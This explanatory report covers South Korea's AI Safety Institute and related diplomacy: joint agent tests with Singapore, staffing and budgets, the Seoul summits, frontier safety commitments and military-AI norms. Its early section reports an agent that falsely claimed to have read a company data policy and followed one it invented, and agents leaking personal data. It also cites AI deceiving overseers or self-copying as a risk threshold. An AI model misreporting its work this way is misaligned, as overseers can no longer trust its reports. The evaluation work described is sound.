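Even the best model failed at least one criterion in more than half of its runs. Most failures were partial, since in the Korean runs the models met 74% to 90% of the correctness criteria and 80% to nearly 100% of the safety criteria. But one leaked phone number is enough to harm a customer, so the share of fully safe runs is more useful than the share of criteria met.

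Agents that completed a task correctly did not necessarily complete it safely. If correctness and safety were unrelated, about 27% of Model A's runs in Korea would have passed on both, but only 17.5% did. One reason is that an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it. When the task was to write public help pages from internal records, Model A met all the correctness criteria but only 58% of the safety criteria.

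Model B did best in both countries, but its share of perfect runs was 14 percentage points higher in Singapore than in Korea. The two countries' tests used the same tasks and judge but different software around the agent. A score from one laboratory therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

The AI judge is another source of error. In an earlier round with 11 tasks, people rechecked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge on 18% of the safety scores, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). In the same round, an agent failed to open a company's data policy, reported that it had read the policy, and then followed one it had made up.

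### The international network

South Korea belongs to a ten-member network that also includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members now concentrate on how to measure what advanced AI can do. Kim had already told MLex that the leading institutes were shifting their focus from hypothetical threats to malicious use of AI, as Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*.

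The network met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network plans to cover agents next.

Kim's practical goal is for other countries to accept Korean test results, so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests in each market. That requires shared methods, but guidance of this kind does not oblige any regulator to accept another country's results.

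### Access to models before release

By August 2026 Korea AISI had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all after their release. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* reports that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model before release. Kim told ZDNet Korea that companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to test something, and that the country needs to secure access through diplomacy and new rules.

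A company can still fix a fault that a test finds after release, but by then people are already using the model. If its weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. Kim says the institute did take part in checks before Kakao and the National Assembly began using AI. Such checks on Korean services are useful, but they don't give the institute access to a foreign company's unreleased model.

Britain and the United States have that access. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take part in pre-release testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's institute tested an unreleased OpenAI model on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack that would take a security expert about 20 hours.

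Korea AISI signed its own agreement with OpenAI in June 2026. According to Digital Today, the two will share methods and benchmarks for testing high-risk uses, exchange technical information for tests in Korean, and work on evaluations that other countries can use. The announced terms do not include access to models before release, but the two sides left specific tasks and dates for later talks, so access could still follow. OpenAI had already signed similar agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and the American and British institutes test its models before release.

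The ministry did not tell Money Today whether it would introduce such a system. It replied that South Korea leads in publishing results, because governments rarely evaluate a commercial model and release the findings. This defence is weak, because in July 2026 alone CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and joined Britain in testing another, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model that was already on the market but whose weights were not yet due for release.

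### Staff and money

Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, obtained figures on the institute's resources in September 2026 and compared them with those of other countries. The table is based on 김 (2026), *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

| Country | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 billion won |
| Britain | about 200 in total, over 100 of them technical | 121.6 billion won |
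| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | 23.2 billion won |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 this year | over 80 billion won |

The Korean and British staff figures count different groups. The Korean six are only the people who test models, in an evaluation office of seven, and exclude the institute's other researchers, while the British 200 are the whole staff. It is fairer to compare the six with Britain's technical staff of more than 100, though some of those may not test models either. The gap is large either way. Forty-two models is also a lot for six people to test, and many of the evaluations were presumably runs of ready-made question sets.

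The institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented. Lee's office considers these too few to thoroughly test models with trillions of parameters or models without safeguards. The agent tests with Singapore largely avoided this problem because the models ran on outside servers. But an institute has to run a large open-weight model itself to examine it in isolation.

Another Democratic Party lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, looked at the government's draft budget for 2027. It gives the Science ministry 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust and 224 times as much, 6.149 trillion won, for performance and infrastructure, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The safety figure is for the whole ministry, not the institute, and covers safety tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments. The larger figure covers model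 development, computing power and data.

The ratio exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because training a model needs far more hardware than testing it. GPU servers account for 3.85 trillion won, and without them the ratio falls to about 84 to one. But safety spending grew by 36% while the rest grew by 116%, which still makes the priorities clear. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September that a country trying to catch up should not slow itself down but does need brakes that work (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*).

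Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and hiring. He says it needs this control to recruit specialists and judge models independently. Leaving ETRI would help with recruitment, but it would do less for independence if the institute's money still came from the Science ministry, which also funds the sovereign models the institute tests.

### What the institute and the ministry plan

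Kim acknowledges that Britain is ahead in testing, but he does not think his institute should do all the testing itself. Judging whether a model helps with chemical weapons takes different expertise from judging whether it makes teenagers dependent on it. He wants specialist companies to handle testing in particular fields and the institute to help them reach an international standard.

He has asked the government for a shielded test facility that Korean companies could share. It would have its own hardware and testing tools and no connection to outside networks, so an agent that went wrong during a test could not reach other systems. The facility would help companies that want their models tested, but it would not require anyone to submit a model.

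The institute also plans to open a public portal, in early 2027 at the earliest, where people could report harm from AI. Staff would give them information or refer them to the responsible agency. A group of 80 volunteers has been reporting errors and risks since November 2026. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned.

The ministry has promised a national plan for AI safety by the end of December 2026. Since October it has been consulting about 25 people from Korean and foreign AI companies, public bodies, universities and other fields. The draft aims for a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger response to the risks of advanced AI, and safer AI in daily life (김, 2026, *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*). There was no sign of the finished plan in the first days of December, and the published outline does not mention access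 to models before release.

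## The Seoul summits on AI safety and military AI

South Korea co-hosted two AI summits in 2024. The AI Seoul Summit in May dealt with the safety of civilian AI, and President Yoon promised there to create the institute that became the Korea AISI. A summit in September dealt with military AI. Governments and companies signed several texts at the two summits, none of them legally binding.

### What governments agreed in May 2024

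The AI Seoul Summit followed the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a video conference of leaders on 21 May, and ministers met the next day. The table draws on the three government texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and the company text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

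| Text | Who signed | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Cooperate on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same leaders | Make safety research compatible and build a network of institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Help identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that remain too dangerous |

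The ten countries were South Korea, Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Australia and Singapore. China had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park but signed none of the government texts in Seoul. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the company commitments.

Yoon's office saw the wider agenda as South Korea's contribution. Seoul added innovation and inclusion to Bletchley's focus on safety, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. This suited the country's industrial policy. For example, the ministers encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips, which Korean firms hope to sell. They also asked for safety tests that account for different languages and cultures, which the Korea AISI has since worked on.

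The most specific government promise was to work out, with companies and researchers, the point at which risks from AI models become severe. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it could substantially help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

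That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, ended without common thresholds. The United States and Britain did not sign even its general declaration, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*. The Statement of Intent had more effect, since the institutes set up their international network within six months.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The 16 companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one.

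Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It first sets a threshold for how much help would be intolerable, such as enough for a novice to complete steps that normally require an expert. It tests the model before release, and during training where appropriate, to see how close it comes to that threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or better protection of the weights against theft, and assesses the risk again. Unless it judges that the safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold, it has promised not to deploy the model, or not to develop it at all.

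This goes further in one respect than Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, which does not expressly forbid developers from releasing a model that remains dangerous. But the commitments are voluntary, and the company sets the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the results. It should take advice from its home government on the thresholds, but only "as appropriate". It can also change its approach if it publicly explains why.

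The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the companies defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Korean models probably fall short, since the government gave up its target of reaching 95% of the leading models' performance. Naver and Samsung may therefore be able to keep their promise without ever holding back a model.

The three teams left in the sovereign model project, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, were not among the 16 signatories. If the planned frontier AI project succeeds, a company that never signed could build the first Korean model to which the commitments would clearly apply. The Science ministry could avoid this by requiring similar commitments from companies that use its GPUs.

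### Naver, Samsung and LG

Naver published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, the month after the summit. The framework treats loss of control over AI systems and their misuse as separate risks. To guard against loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, and sooner if a system's capabilities have grown sixfold. Naver uses computing power as a rough indicator of capability, so going from a training run of 2 × 10^24 operations to one of 1.2 × 10^25 would trigger an early evaluation, even though both are below the Act's threshold of 10^26.

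For misuse, Naver uses a matrix that sorts systems by whether their purpose is general or special and whether their need for safety measures is low or high. If the need is low, Naver releases a general-purpose system and monitors it afterwards, but gives a special-purpose system, such as one for work with biochemical substances, only to qualified users. If the need is high, Naver holds back either kind of system until it has reduced the risk.

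The schedule is easy to check, but the matrix leaves a lot to Naver's judgement. Under the commitments, companies are supposed to describe specific situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, but an outsider cannot tell from a choice between "low" and "high" which test result would stop a release.

Samsung has also published a document called an AI Safety Framework. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, linked to it on Samsung's website in the March 2025 edition of its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But the December 2025 edition lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and Samsung is not one of them, presumably because METR did not think the document met its definition.

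LG AI Research reviews the ethical impact of each of its research projects and reports the results every year. These reviews can catch problems such as bias or misuse of personal data early, when they are easier to fix, and they include ordinary products that a frontier framework would not cover. Unlike a threshold, they do not set in advance how dangerous a model must be before the company stops.

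Ten of the twelve companies on METR's list, including Naver, were among the 16 original signatories. By METR's count, the other six had still not published the framework they promised ten months after the deadline. If the documents from Samsung and IBM that METR cited in March also count, the number falls to four. Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the commitments. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company would hold back a finished model, especially in South Korea, where the Korea AISI tests models only after their release.

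### REAIM: three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each ended with a document that states could choose to endorse.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
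|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | no | no |

The Hague document was mainly an appeal to take the subject seriously. The Blueprint developed this into 20 paragraphs of principles and recommendations, reproduced in full in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). Besides weapons, the Blueprint covers uses such as software that advises commanders, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It says states should test these systems, review whether they are lawful and train the people who use them.

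The Blueprint states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and calls for "appropriate human involvement", including human judgement and control over the use of force. The word "appropriate" leaves room for very different practices. An army could claim to follow the Blueprint whether it requires a soldier to approve every shot or lets a weapon choose its own targets within an area and time that a commander has set.

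The paragraph on nuclear weapons is stricter. Under it, states should keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. This covers the warnings and analysis that reach a leader as well as the launch itself, so an AI system that mistook a rocket test for an attack would be a concern even if it could not launch a weapon.

Representatives of more than 90 states attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). About a third of the states did not endorse the resulting document. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China took part but did not sign it.

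Support was weaker still in A Coruña, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45 countries, including South Korea. The signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and agreed to share information about national oversight where security allows.

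The 2026 document leaves out human control over nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, calls the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. But the United States, Britain and France had all accepted the nuclear paragraph in Seoul. RSIS also blames the drop in support on the summit's delay from 2025 and on worse relations between the United States and both China and Europe.

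A commission of experts set up by the REAIM process made five core recommendations in September 2025. The states in A Coruña took up two of them, on ethical and legal principles and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. They left out a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. The forum and the network would have addressed the Blueprint's lack of implementation guidance and institutional support, which RSIS (2025) had already pointed out. By late February 2026, no country had announced a fourth summit.

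### Voluntary norms or a treaty

Many states and campaigners want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

An expert group in Geneva spent three years on a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the text from the group's final session in September 2026 was weaker, and 박 reported in October that wording on human control had been removed.

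The convention's members took up the decision at a conference in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had majority support. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the two countries weakened the proposal over five days. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of 21 November the conference settled on a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that whether the instrument will be legally binding remains undecided and that Israel had also opposed stronger wording.

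South Korea's position is closer to the American one than to that of the treaty's supporters. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and Poland in proposing draft articles for the Geneva talks. The articles would have banned autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law, instead of adding new prohibitions.

The main argument for voluntary norms is that states that would refuse a treaty may accept them, and other governments can then press those states to comply. States can also agree on principles without first defining autonomous weapons, and can revise the principles as the technology changes. The Blueprint calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach". It also covers decision-support software, which a treaty on autonomous weapons could miss. Such software can shape a war by proposing hundreds of targets a day, even if a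 person approves each one.

Treaty supporters reply that armies are already using these weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, said after the November conference that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. A voluntary principle gives a government little reason to give up a useful weapon, especially if its enemy has one.

The events of 2026 weaken the argument about participation. The United States signed the voluntary text in 2024 but not the one in 2026, and China has signed neither. The treaty effort also suffered that year, because Russia and the United States could use the consensus rule to stop talks that most states wanted. Løvold concludes that supporters must now look outside the convention. One precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which a group of willing states negotiated without the largest military powers.

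South Korea never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, because it relies on mines along its border with North Korea. It would probably have similar objections to a strict treaty on autonomous weapons. Voluntary norms let a country in that position help set limits without giving up systems it may want to use.

### Military AI at home

Article 4 of the AI Basic Act exempts AI used only for national defence or security. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption, and military systems remain subject to the laws of war. But the exemption is odd for a country that promotes human control abroad, because the Act requires human supervision when a company uses high-impact AI to screen job applicants but not when the army uses an autonomous weapon.

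The gap matters because the defence ministry plans to use more of these systems. Its Defence Innovation 4.0 plan of March 2023 would move unmanned systems in stages from remote control to partial autonomy and then to autonomy. The armed forces need replacements for soldiers because their numbers fell by a fifth in six years, to about 450,000 by mid-2025, and South Korea has too few young men to make up the loss through conscription.

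The exemption is based on the assumption that other bodies will regulate military AI, but Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim, who wrote the CSIS analysis, find no clear legal basis for such regulation outside the Act either. Since March 2025, an interagency group under the president's National Security Office has dealt with AI threats to national security, with the National Intelligence Service as coordinator. Bae and Kim think this arrangement leaves the agencies' roles unclear. They propose a separate institution for AI and national security because the Korea AISI mainly looks at risks from the private sector.

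In November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee made filling this gap one of its four principles for AI legislation, and ministries are to prioritise a separate law for defence and national security, according to 김. Two years earlier, South Korea hosted the summit whose Blueprint recommended national policies and, where appropriate, legislation on military AI.

The committee has not settled what the law will contain. Bae and Kim want a legal basis mainly so that the armed forces can plan and use AI with more confidence, and a law could provide that without restricting anything. It could also turn the Blueprint's principles into duties, for example by specifying who must approve an attack, how the armed forces must test a system and who is responsible for its mistakes. South Korea could do this without waiting for the talks in Geneva, and would then have something more concrete than a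 summit declaration to show other governments.

### The United Nations, APEC and the OECD

At the United Nations, South Korea and the Netherlands proposed the first resolution specifically on military AI. The General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted it on 6 November 2024, affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the secretary-general to collect states' views, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024). A second resolution in 2025 called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, and *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reports the adoption of a third. At the 2025 APEC summit in Gyeongju, all 21 members, including the United States and China, adopted an AI initiative that South Korea had proposed for 2026 to 2030. The initiative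 covers growth, skills and infrastructure, and South Korea offered to set up an Asia-Pacific AI centre. The Korean official Min Wonki chaired the expert group that prepared the AI principles OECD members adopted in May 2019.
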